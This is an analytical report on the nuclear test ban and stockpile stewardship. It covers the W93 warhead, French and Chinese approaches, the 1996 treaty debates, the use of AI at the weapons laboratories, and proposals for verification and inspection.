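At a congressional hearing in February 2020, Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, repeatedly declined to call the W93 a warhead, preferring "new program of record". Richard and another official insisted that the W93 would use an existing nuclear package, according to Physics Today's *Take your pick*. Charles Verdon, who then ran the NNSA's warhead programmes, told reporters that the design was based on a device the United States had tested in Nevada, as Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported.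 An NNSA fact sheet (2023) is broader, saying that all the key nuclear components will be based on designs that are "currently deployed and/or previously tested". In 2024 the energy secretary and the NNSA's head told senators that the W93 was "based on existing designs", according to The Washington Times (2024).

These statements could describe quite different warheads. An existing nuclear package would mean very little change. A package "based on" a tested design might be new in some respects, which the National Research Council would call replacement. Many experts quoted by Physics Today thought that a warhead with new nuclear components would need testing. They and the officials could both be right, depending on how much the W93 differs from tested designs, which the public record does not settle.

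The NNSA classes the W93 as a "warhead acquisition", a category for warheads that meet a military need no existing warhead can meet. Under the NNSA (2024) definition, such a warhead must be based on previously tested designs and components and must not require another explosive test to certify. The classification does not show that the W93's designers have met these requirements.

The Navy announced in September 2026 that the W93 warhead and the body that carries it through the atmosphere had entered engineering and manufacturing development, according to Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026). Engineers will now finish the production design and show that factories can make it. The laboratories have not yet certified the warhead, so for now it is weak evidence for what stewardship can achieve.

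### France

France has gone further and put into service a warhead that it never tested in its final form. It started from the opposite assumption to the one behind American change discipline. Its 2008 defence white paper, quoted by the National Research Council, argued that France could not guarantee identical copies of its old warheads without nuclear testing, because small differences in materials and manufacture might matter and it would have no way to check. France therefore chose a "robust warhead", designed to tolerate such differences.

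The robust design still depended on tests, and France used its last series, in 1995 and 1996, to validate the concept. It then closed and dismantled its Pacific test site. Its scientists completed the work with supercomputers, an X-ray machine and a large laser, in a simulation programme much like the American one. The first warhead of this kind, for an air-launched missile, entered service in 2009, and one for submarines followed in the 2010s. French officials describe both as guaranteed by simulation.

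The French case shows that a state can certify and deploy a warhead without testing the finished design. But the French designers had tested the basic concept in a nuclear explosion, and they knew before the last tests what they needed to learn from them. The United States stopped testing in 1992 without such a final series for the W93, so its designers have to rely on tests carried out for other purposes, though they have many more of these than France does.

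### Britain, Russia and China

Britain's programme relies partly on American evidence. Britain has no nuclear test site of its own, its weapons establishment works closely with the American laboratories, and the NNSA says that the W93 programme is synchronised with Britain's modernisation.

Russia keeps two design laboratories, at Sarov and Snezhinsk, and runs a programme that the National Research Council describes as similar to stockpile stewardship. China has modernised its forces since its last test in 1996. In 2012 the Council judged that Russia and China had both shown they could modernise their forces under a moratorium, though much of the modernisation it described concerned missiles and submarines rather than warheads. It expected all five established nuclear powers to be able to modify their warheads without testing, as long as the changes stayed within the range of their past tests.

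That range varies greatly between states. China has a small test archive, so the same rule confines its designers more tightly than American or Russian ones. The Council noted as an exception that a state might obtain another's test results or designs by espionage or as a gift, but it did not examine this possibility.

### The argument for testing anyway

The 2012 committee made its favourable verdict conditional on the United States having enough money, skilled staff, modern factories, regular inspections and adequate margins. The country would also have to keep linking calculations to experiments. The committee was particularly worried that a shrinking share of the weapons budget was going to technical work.

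Others doubt that any amount of money would be enough. In 2009 a congressional commission on nuclear strategy split over the treaty, and the members who opposed ratification argued that "full validation of these programs is likely to require testing over time" (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). In October 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued more simply that a country is safer if it knows what it has and makes sure that it "operates properly" (Losey (2025), in *Experts*).

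The commission members had a point if full validation means checking the whole model against a complete warhead as it is today, with aged or remade parts, because only an explosion could do that. The disagreement is about whether that check is necessary. One explosion would show that one device worked on one day, which is little evidence about the others unless scientists also understand why it worked. The laboratories argue that they now have this understanding, and that wide margins protect against the remaining errors. Their argument is convincing for a warhead close to a tested design, but it gets weaker with every change.

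States can also discover problems after they stop testing. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States found safety problems in weapons already in production. Its laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments, with yields of less than a pound of TNT, to resolve them, and President Eisenhower decided that these did not count as nuclear tests. The zero-yield reading of the treaty would forbid them today. But when the 2012 committee asked the laboratories whether they wanted to resume such experiments, the directors preferred to spend the money on modelling and on experiments the treaty allows.

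### Artificial intelligence in the weapons laboratories

Weapons scientists have long tried new ways to calculate. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that in 1943, physicists at Los Alamos had people with desk calculators race IBM punched-card machines on the same problem. The people kept pace for two days before they tired.

The laboratories now use AI in two main ways. The older is machine learning trained on data from experiments and simulations. A full simulation can take a supercomputer a long time, but a model trained on many finished simulations, called a surrogate, can estimate the result of a new one almost at once. Researchers can use it to explore many more possibilities and save the full simulation for the most interesting ones. However, the surrogate reproduces the simulation's errors and adds some of its own.

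Since 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has had a project called Vidya that adapts machine learning to weapons work, with the aim of making design more efficient and supporting decisions about the stockpile. Its stated research goals include learning from sparse data and producing models that scientists can validate and explain. Those are the right problems to work on, because a stockpile with a fixed test archive has little full-scale data and someone has to defend each conclusion in the yearly assessment. The list describes goals rather than measured improvements.

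Large language models are a newer tool. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia can also use it. The NNSA's acting head said the agency was already using its computers with AI to analyse measurements, design better experiments and run its facilities better. Los Alamos said it also planned to study plutonium ageing. The announcement contained no results from weapons work.

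Vox's reporter visited Los Alamos in January 2026 and found scientists relying increasingly on AI in their research. One physicist uses it to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator and described it as "just more math". Vox's account is independent evidence that staff find the tools useful, but it does not show how much the tools have improved any judgement about a warhead.

### A test vehicle, not a warhead

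The best-documented result is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a warhead would undergo in flight. It contains no nuclear explosive. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, AI tools helped engineers design its internal structure, place its sensors and power supplies, and make it withstand heat and stress. AFCEA reported that the engineers connected the AI to their simulation software so it could try one version after another. Previously they had to set up each variation by hand. They then 3D-printed the structure, which is about 3.4 metres tall, in less than six days.

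In May 2026 a balloon carried a half-size version of the vehicle over a test range in Utah and dropped it. The NNSA (2026) reports two successful flight tests that month, from a height of about 10 kilometres, and says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia also gives the factor of 15, but says the work took five months instead of the usual two years or so, which would make it about five times faster rather than seven.

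The speed-up is real and large, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of it came from AI and how much from 3D printing, because there was no parallel project without AI for comparison. Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator not meant for production, and a drop from a balloon is much gentler than a warhead's flight from a missile.

The NNSA plans to go well beyond this. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, wrote in September 2026 that the Genesis Mission, the government's AI programme for the national laboratories, would be used "to improve warhead designs, discover new strategic materials, and accelerate production timelines". In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) also looked forward to tailored nuclear weapons beyond those now planned, produced quickly enough to influence a rival's decisions. He stressed that the commercial model behind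 Aires Tide runs on isolated classified computers, with safeguards configured for government use, and that AI would support human experts without replacing their judgement or accountability. In July the NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision.

Aires Tide is also a poor guide to how well AI would do with the nuclear part of a warhead, because engineers could build the vehicle, drop it and compare the measurements with the prediction. If the AI had exploited a mistake in the simulation, the flight might have exposed it. Under a test ban, nobody can check a complete nuclear design this way.

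That matters more for AI than for a cautious human designer. A program that searches thousands of designs for the best score tends to pick those whose predicted performance is too high, because an error in a design's favour raises its score just as a real advantage would. These errors can grow as the search moves further from the tested designs. Researchers can reduce the problem by penalising designs with uncertain predictions, which in practice keeps the search close to the tested designs.

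AI may still strengthen stewardship in more modest ways, by improving what the laboratories know about existing warheads. It could find patterns in inspection records, recover more information from old test measurements, or help scientists choose experiments that reduce the largest uncertainties. The laboratories could check much of this work against data they already have or can legally collect.

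## Does design by simulation defeat the purpose of a test ban?

Computer modelling comes first on the US State Department's list of activities that the 1996 treaty permits, which the National Research Council reprinted in 2012. A state can therefore obey the treaty to the letter and go on designing warheads. Critics have said since the negotiations that this makes the ban hollow. Their argument has four steps:

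1. The monitoring network detects explosions. It cannot detect calculations or laboratory work.
2. A ban on explosions limits weapons only as far as new weapons need explosions.
3. Simulation, together with experiments that the treaty allows, can replace the explosions.
4. A state can therefore comply fully and still develop new weapons, and no sensor will show it.

The first two steps are sound, and the conclusion follows if the third is true. The American record shows that simulation can replace explosions for checking old warheads, but it is much less clear that simulation can replace them for proving a new type.

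### Breaking the ban and outgrowing it

A test ban can fail because a state secretly breaks it, as the United States says Russia and China have done. It can also fail when every state complies, if designers no longer need nuclear explosions to develop weapons. Better seismometers and on-site inspections would make secret tests riskier, but they would not help in the second case, because there would be no secret explosions to detect.

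Arguments about the treaty often confuse a failure to detect tests with a failure to restrain weapons designers. Even if the network can catch a 500-tonne explosion, the ban may not restrain designers, and a five-tonne explosion that escapes notice may teach them very little.

The treaty's preamble helps to explain why critics feel cheated. It presents the end of nuclear explosions as a way to hold back improvements to existing weapons and to stop work on "advanced new types" (quoted in Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026, *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*). But Article I forbids only explosions, so the preamble is in effect a forecast of what will happen once they stop, and critics think that forecast is wrong.

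### India's objection

While the treaty was being negotiated, India argued that banning only explosions would let the nuclear powers keep developing weapons. In January 1996 its negotiator in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, asked for a text with no loophole for developing weapons by "either explosive based or non-explosive" work, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). In a speech on 20 June, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Ghose said India had wanted to stop the nuclear powers from refining their arsenals "at their test sites and in their laboratories", but the draft was only a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty".

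By August, Ghose was naming subcritical testing, advanced computer simulation and lasers as the technologies that worried India. India expected them to lead to "fourth generation nuclear weapons", according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). To prevent this, Outlook India reported, India wanted to delete the word "explosion" from the ban, which would have extended it to laboratory tests and computer simulation.

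Other governments shared the complaint. Iran's delegate, Sirous Nasseri, argued that a treaty allowing simulations and subcritical tests was not comprehensive (the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996)). Prakash Shah, India's ambassador in New York, said that by India's count almost every Non-Aligned country that spoke in the General Assembly debate had objected to non-explosive testing (the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996)). Most of these countries evidently still thought the treaty worth having, because the vote was 158 to three, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against it. According to IPPNW, the main argument for accepting the draft was that a legal norm would stigmatise testing.

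Pakistan's delegate, Munir Akram, gave a fuller answer. He agreed that the scope should have been wider but supported the draft because it would still help to constrain new types of weapon and improvements to old ones. He was disputing the third step of the critics' argument, since a ban can constrain new types only if designers still need explosions.

Stephen Ledogar, the US disarmament ambassador, responded by calling India "insincere" and saying that it opposed the ban only to keep its own nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996), an American-funded broadcaster. There was some evidence for this. Ghose had told the conference that India would accept no restraint on its capability while others kept their weapons. A later account by a participant, NIAS's *India and the CTBT negotiations*, acknowledges that India had clearly already decided to build weapons. India tested in May 1998. But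 a government can make a good argument for selfish reasons, and Ledogar's charge does not answer India's point about laboratories.

India's proposal addressed the risk that a test ban might stop limiting weapons, but it had a serious flaw of its own. No station can detect a computer simulation, so a country could very easily have broken a ban that covered simulation without being caught.

The behaviour of the testing states also suggests that simulation had not replaced explosions by 1996. Ghose complained that they justified tests during the talks partly as a source of data for computer models. According to IPPNW, France and China said they needed final tests before they could stop. If their models had been good enough without new explosions, they would have had little reason to test despite public anger. India also tested two years later despite the political consequences, though it may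 have wanted to display a weapon as much as to learn about one.

### The charge against the American laboratories

In 1997 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published *End Run*, a report by Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie. It examined an Energy Department planning document known as the Green Book, which the group had sued to obtain. According to RFE/RL's *Report Says U.S. Working On New Nuclear Designs* (1997), the group's main charge was that the laboratories planned to get round the ban with methods such as "virtual testing" on supercomputers. McKinzie accepted that only an explosion could violate the letter of the treaty, but he accused the government of bad faith.

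McKinzie's best evidence was a replacement warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. The plan described it as a "new design" that would not need an underground test for certification. Robert Bell, an arms control adviser to President Clinton, denied that the United States was developing new types of warhead. An Energy Department spokeswoman said the programme was meant to make sure the country never had to test again, but acknowledged that it included keeping the ability to design replacements.

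The two sides were using the word "new" differently. Bell could deny work on a new type of weapon, meaning one with a new military purpose, while the laboratories drew up a new design for an existing purpose. The treaty does not use either term to limit what a state may do. Russia's deputy atomic minister, Lev Ryabev, took advantage of this when he told reporters about an American bomb designed to tunnel into the ground. He called it a permitted upgrade because the nuclear warhead inside had not changed, and added that Russia was equally free to upgrade its weapons.

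In a later paper, the NRDC proposed a clearer way to separate work that fits the intent of a test ban from work that does not, based on whether the work changes the nuclear explosive package. It chose the package because that is the part of a warhead nobody can fully test under the ban. The rule is easy to understand but very strict. Three of the five one-off certifications then planned, including that of the W87, followed changes to the package, so much of the work that kept the old warheads in service would have counted as contrary to the ban's intent.

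In the decades since that prediction, the United States has worked on new designs but has not put a new warhead into service. The ban may be part of the reason, but Congress's refusal to fund the Reliable Replacement Warhead and a long period with little military demand for new types explain this at least as well.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales think the critics' case is now stronger because conditions have changed. The American strategy of 1994 said that no new weapons were being designed, whereas the 2018 nuclear policy review argued against any fixed ban on designing them. The latest stewardship plan aims to define warheads for "anticipated future threats". Research and technology funding for stewardship rose from $2 billion in 2019 to $4.2 billion in the 2026 budget request. Prager and Córdova Carrizales conclude that stewardship gives the United States the advantages of testing without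 the tests, and so violates the spirit of the treaty.

Parts of their article fit poorly with that conclusion. They call the ban an enormous success that has slowed weapons development in nuclear-armed states. They also warn that new designs could create pressure inside the United States to test again. Both claims are plausible, but they imply that explosions still provide something that simulation does not.

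### What the defenders claim

Defenders of the test ban reply that simulation can maintain confidence in an old warhead without establishing confidence in a new one. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* separately considers whether the United States can keep confidence in its existing arsenal and how far the treaty constrains new types of warhead.

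*Nuclear Testing*, a JASON report of August 1995 (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues 1995), reviewed every type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. It expressed high confidence in all of them and concluded that this confidence could last for decades without tests, given steady support for stewardship. It found that tests of up to 500 tonnes would help only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn a complete ban into a treaty with a yield limit, and it gave such tests a lower priority than stewardship. According to the Acronym Institute, the report and the outcry over renewed French testing persuaded Clinton to choose a true zero-yield ban.

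The study does not show that simulation can produce new weapons, because it assumed that the United States would continue a policy, first announced by President Bush in 1992, of developing no new designs. It also warned against changes meant as improvements, which might make a reliable warhead less reliable. If a serious fault ever destroyed confidence in a weapon, the study said, fixing it might take tests above 10 kilotons. The United States could then use the treaty's clause that lets a state withdraw to protect its supreme interests.

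The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* attacked the ban in 1995 for assuming that America would need no new nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation feared that the treaty would stop the United States from developing weapons, whereas India thought it would leave the nuclear powers free to do so.

The National Research Council took a middle position in 2012, concluding that states can deploy new designs with confidence only within the range of their past tests. Its examples of designs outside that range were advanced concepts that the United States studied while it was still testing, but which the laboratories never turned into weapons because the military did not need them. Doing so would have taken several explosions of more than a kiloton, and the Council thought it probably still would.

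This reply depends on the words "with confidence". A government that demands near-certainty will not deploy an unproven design, and American officials have come close to that standard. In 2007, for example, they chose the replacement warhead that was closer to a tested one. But Prager and Córdova Carrizales argue that no adversary would bet on American weapons failing, so tiny technical doubts hardly matter for deterrence. If they are right, a less cautious state could deploy an untested warhead and expect its rivals to take it seriously. The ban therefore restrains new designs partly because nuclear-armed governments insist on proof that their weapons work.

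### A thousand tests, 45 tests, or none

The critics' argument is strongest for the United States and Russia. The 1995 study could draw on about 150 American tests of modern weapons from the previous 20 years alone, more than three times as many as China has carried out in its history. Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, argues that designers learn less from each further test. The two largest programmes therefore gave up the least when they stopped, and simulation, checked against so many past tests, makes up for most of what they lost. For them, the ban now mainly hinders the development of radically new types of weapon.

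China, with 45 tests, gave up more. Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, heard a veteran of the Chinese testing programme speak in Beijing in 2002. The veteran told colleagues that Washington and Moscow had wanted the ban to lock in their lead. A NIAS passage partly supports this. John Holum, an American official, reportedly told the writer during the talks that the United States was concentrating on constraining Russia and China.

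Alam and Singh (2026), Indian analysts who study China's position, reach a similar view in *The Return of Nuclear Testing*. They judge that progress in subcritical experiments cannot entirely replace test data, and that markedly different or lighter Chinese warheads would probably need new explosions. China could avoid testing by relying on designs it has already proved. They also report that some analysts in China see a possible American return to testing as an opportunity to fill technical gaps, which suggests that Chinese computers cannot yet fill them.

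Kulacki is less sure that the gap remains. He thinks China and the United States may now both be able to develop reliable new designs without explosions. He gives no evidence for this, and Alam and Singh have no access to Chinese laboratories either, so the public record cannot settle the question. China is investing in alternatives to explosive tests. Prager and Córdova Carrizales point to satellite images of a large fusion laboratory under construction in Sichuan, with an experiment bay about 50 per cent bigger than that of the American National Ignition Facility. The laboratory could supply new measurements, but not of a complete warhead exploding.

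A test ban does not limit the size of an arsenal, because a state can build as many copies of a proven warhead as it has plutonium and uranium for. China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since 2020 without an acknowledged test.

A country that has never tested a nuclear weapon has no data of its own to check a simulation against. To trust a modern hydrogen bomb, it would still need explosions that monitors would probably detect, so simulation does little to free it from the ban where the ban matters most. The ban never stopped countries from developing simple fission weapons. Mexico's delegate told the conference in March 1996 that tests were "not indispensable" for first-generation weapons, according to the United Nations (1996). The Council added that India, Pakistan and perhaps North Korea had acquired militarily significant arsenals with only a few tests, none of them hidden.

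So the ban limits states unequally, and simulation widens the difference, because states that tested more before 1996 can do more without testing now. This answers the charge that the treaty limits nothing, but it also supports India's other complaint, that the text reflected the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States".

### Does AI change the answer?

In the 1990s, the argument was about simulations that people set up and interpreted. AI can do part of that work, and the NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, expects it to improve warhead designs. If AI also lets the laboratories develop new types of weapon without a nuclear test, they will be doing what the preamble said the ban would end.

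Some older findings support expecting better computing to matter. Drell and colleagues traced past warhead problems mainly to inadequate design work, which they blamed partly on the limited knowledge and computers of the time. AI might catch some such mistakes. The National Research Council predicted in 2012 that technical barriers to new nuclear states would keep falling as computing power became cheaper and knowledge spread.

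The case for doubting that simulation defeats the purpose of a test ban is that designers lack evidence more than computing power. After a decade of rapid growth in computing power, the Council still tied confidence to the range of past tests. Alam and Singh make the same argument about China, which they think cannot use computation alone to go beyond what its 45 tests support. An AI model trained on simulations adds no new full-scale test results.

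AI should therefore help most where the test archive is largest, because it can recover more from old measurements and check its predictions against them. It would let American and Russian designers do more within the range they have tested, and perhaps extend that range. It would help China less. A newcomer's main obstacle is still obtaining plutonium or uranium, which the Council considered at least as great a barrier as any limit on testing.

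AI could still weaken the ban without replacing explosive tests. If it gives designers promising warheads faster than they can confirm that they work, the pressure to test that worries Prager and Córdova Carrizales will grow. Leaders might also trust the predictions too much and deploy untested warheads. The ban would then no longer restrain them, even if the predictions were wrong, because leaders decide what to deploy based on what they believe about their weapons.

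## What else could be checked, and who would agree to it?

Most proposals for strengthening the test ban would make explosions easier to detect. They range from extra seismometers, which would barely affect a host country, to foreign inspectors drilling into the country's test site. None of them would show what weapons designers do on computers. Limits on computing, laboratories and warhead factories would be a separate step, and governments have shown much less interest in them.

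### Seismic stations closer to the test sites

In October 2026 Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposed that Russia, China and the United States voluntarily accept additional monitoring stations on or near their old test sites. The CTBTO or another independent body would run the stations.

A few seismic stations within 200 km of Lop Nur, on different sides of it, would probably have settled the location and depth of the source of the disputed June 2020 signal. Four arrays already monitor Russia's site on Novaya Zemlya, and an event of the same magnitude there would have been above their detection threshold.

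Even nearby seismometers could not tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, or detect experiments with yields of a few kilograms. The host could also interrupt data transmission, as the State Department says China has often done with the stations already on its territory. An independent operator would make tampering harder, but the host could still stop the data from leaving the country.

Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its Nevada site. Newsday's report of the speech does not say when China refused. It quotes China's ambassador rejecting the accusation of a test, but includes no comment from the ambassador on the stations. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States called for talks on monitoring, including the ability to detect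 tests "of any yield". Neither Russia nor China has publicly agreed to new stations.

Moscow accepted something similar in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences under which American seismologists set up instruments around the test site in Kazakhstan. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had paused testing and wanted a ban, so he had a reason to show that monitoring could work.

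### Visits to each other's sites

On 6 October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN's source said that China raised the idea first and that the talks covered the US Energy Department's laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), summarizing the reports, said the Americans were also willing to discuss test sites. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) stressed that the contacts were informal and took place mainly around meetings of the five established nuclear powers.

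China denied the story within three days. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the reports did not match the facts, according to Sputnik. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that senior Chinese officials also denied having proposed the visits. An official may have suggested the visits without Beijing ever adopting the idea, which would explain both accounts, but nobody has published a document that would settle the question.

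The five powers met in New York that same week, and none has publicly described the result. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks" in a declaration that does not mention testing or visits (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals.

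Visits to a test site can help other countries estimate the yields of tests there. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to see China's Lop Nur test site. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how he walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of drilled rock, because American specialists wanted to know how well the ground there would transmit seismic waves. Other Americans followed, including intelligence staff, and saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. According to Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what they learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later allowed the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely.

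That history supports the case for visits, but it also gives China a reason to be wary of them. Visitors see only what the host chooses to show them. They could learn what a new tunnel is for, but they would learn little about what happened in an old one years earlier. The United States has taken the head of the CTBTO and a group of diplomats round its Nevada site, according to the NNSA. In March 2026, China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant in Chongqing, but the plant was retired.

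Political disputes unrelated to testing can also end such contacts. In July 2024 China broke off talks with Washington on nuclear risks because of American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) suggested that the spring 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty call for consultations about activities at former test sites, but the conference ended without an agreed document. Washington said that it had given Russia and China detailed proposals that covered testing, but diplomats could not confirm to Davenport that a written proposal existed.

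### Measuring an explosion together

The closest precedent for intrusive cooperation is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. By then, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons, had waited 14 years to enter into force. The US Senate had not approved it, and disputes over Soviet cheating were holding it up (Michael Krepon, *Joint Verification Experiments*, 2011).

To settle their dispute over yields, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory. The United States fired a device called Kearsarge in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union fired one at its site in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both had planned yields of 100 to 150 kilotons. Each side recorded both explosions with distant seismometers and with instruments close to the device, which tracked how fast the shock wave spread through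 the rock. A stronger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the close-in measurements gave a yield that did not depend on seismic magnitude and could be compared with the seismic estimate.

In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules that let each side take measurements at the other's larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it came into force in December. It still matters for any American return to testing because it requires 200 days' notice of a test, according to the Arms Control Association. American officials have estimated that they could carry out a limited test, meant mainly as a signal, in six to ten months. To test in six months, Washington would have to notify Moscow more than two weeks before preparations began.

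The experiment worked partly because both countries were testing openly and had explosions the other could measure. It had to determine the size of declared tests, not find hidden ones. The nearest equivalent under a moratorium would be to let foreign scientists measure the radiation from subcritical experiments, as the NNSA's head offered in 2023.

China could also set off a declared chemical explosion of known size at Lop Nur. Seismologists could then compare its signal at the station in Kazakhstan with the 2020 record. The 1996 treaty encourages chemical explosions for calibrating the monitoring network. But while the Soviet Union had something to gain in 1988 from correcting American yield estimates, China maintains that the American accusation does not deserve an answer.

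### Inspection on demand

Visits and joint experiments need the host's consent each time. Under the 1996 treaty, states would consent to inspections in advance. Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious event on another party's territory, and a vote would decide whether it went ahead. The main rules are in Article IV, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and in the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

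| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Data from the IMS, a state's own lawfully obtained technical data, or both |
| Explanation | The accused state has 72 hours to respond when asked |
| Decision | The Executive Council votes within 96 hours of the request; at least 30 of its 51 members must approve |
| Arrival | Inspectors reach the country within six days of the request |
| First report | Within 25 days of approval; work then continues unless a majority of the Council stops it |
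| Duration | 60 days, with up to 70 more if a majority of the Council agrees |
| Area | Up to 1,000 square kilometres, and no more than 50 km across |
| Drilling | Needs separate approval from a majority of the Council |

The deadlines are short because some evidence, such as small aftershocks and radioactive xenon, fades within weeks. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (Continued)* also requires a party to issue visas within 48 hours of an application from an approved inspector, so the party cannot use paperwork to keep a team out.

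The vote is a harder obstacle because 30 members must vote in favour. An abstention therefore counts as a vote against, and 22 reluctant governments could block an inspection. China insisted on 30 votes at the end of the negotiations, when the draft required only a simple majority. An accuser would have to persuade governments with no stake in the dispute, and would do better with data they could examine than with secret intelligence. To discourage malicious requests, the Council may make a state that abuses the procedure pay for the inspection.

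Of the measures proposed so far, an inspection has the best chance of showing that a past explosion was nuclear, because inspectors can collect gas and, with approval, drill for debris. It would work best on an underground explosion whose location is known accurately, and badly against experiments of a few kilograms in sealed vessels. The host may also cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to parts of the area.

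No state can use these rules yet, because the Executive Council will exist only once the treaty enters into force. Until then, no signatory has to admit inspectors. A government could still invite them, but none of the accused states has done so.

In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the CTBT "an unverifiable treaty", and Yeaw argued that its monitoring system could not check a strict zero-yield standard. Yeaw is right about the smallest explosions, which even inspectors might miss. But inspections would help with an event the size of the one at Lop Nur, and they are unavailable partly because the United States, among other states, has not ratified the treaty.

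### Could anyone limit the simulations?

India's attempt to extend the ban to laboratories failed in 1996. In April 1997 Hans Bethe, the physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War, proposed a voluntary limit in a letter to President Clinton. Bethe wrote that if he were president, he would not fund computer work, or even creative thought, aimed at new categories of nuclear weapons. A government could adopt this rule by changing its budget, but its rivals would have no good way to check whether it was complying.

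Monitoring computers is difficult because weapons laboratories run their codes on the same kinds of machines used for climate or materials research. Satellite images and electricity use may show that a large computer is running, but not what it is calculating. To find out, inspectors would have to examine the programs and their inputs, which would expose the host's warhead designs. If the inspectors came from countries without nuclear weapons, the check could give them knowledge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep from spreading.

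A limit on computing speed would fare no better. In 2000 the fastest computer at an American weapons laboratory, ASCI White at Livermore, could perform about 12 trillion calculations a second. A single Nvidia H100, a chip sold for AI work since 2022, can perform several times as many at the same precision. A limit low enough to hinder weapons designers would therefore affect universities and companies everywhere.

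Governments have instead tried to deny computers to their rivals. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing institutions because it believed their machines were being used for nuclear explosive work. China's main weapons laboratory had been under similar restrictions since 1997. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the laboratory had still bought advanced American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. Export controls can raise a rival's costs, but they are not an agreed limit and provide no information about what the rival is designing.

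Limits on experimental laboratories would be easier to check, because giant lasers and underground test chambers show up in satellite images during construction. But these facilities also help states keep old warheads reliable, so limiting them would weaken the stewardship programme and strengthen the argument for testing again.

### Counting warheads and materials instead

Arms control proposals have focused on weapons and the materials in them because inspectors can count, weigh and seal physical objects. International inspectors already account for plutonium and uranium in civil nuclear programmes. The plants that produce these materials are also much harder to hide than a computer simulation.

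France, which chairs the talks among the five established nuclear powers, has asked them to discuss a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that sustain the chain reaction. All of them except China have already declared that they have stopped production. The US government says that China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, and a production halt would limit further growth.

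Unlike a test ban, a limit on materials would cap the number of warheads. It would still allow designers to put old plutonium into new types of warhead, which suits the United States and Russia because they have large stocks left from the Cold War.

Warhead production is harder to limit than the supply of materials, because factories that refurbish old warheads can also make new ones. Inspectors could count the warheads leaving a plant, but to tell a refurbished warhead from one with a new design, they might need to see details that every nuclear power keeps secret.

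The Arms Control Association has suggested a simpler first step: all five powers would stop deploying additional strategic launchers, such as long-range missiles. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has an estimated 550. States can count most of these by satellite, without inspecting warheads, and the freeze would limit how many weapons of any design a state could deliver at long range. China would have to accept the freeze while it had fewer launchers than the United States or Russia. In February 2026 its ambassador in Geneva called the demand that it join three-way arms control talks "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible".
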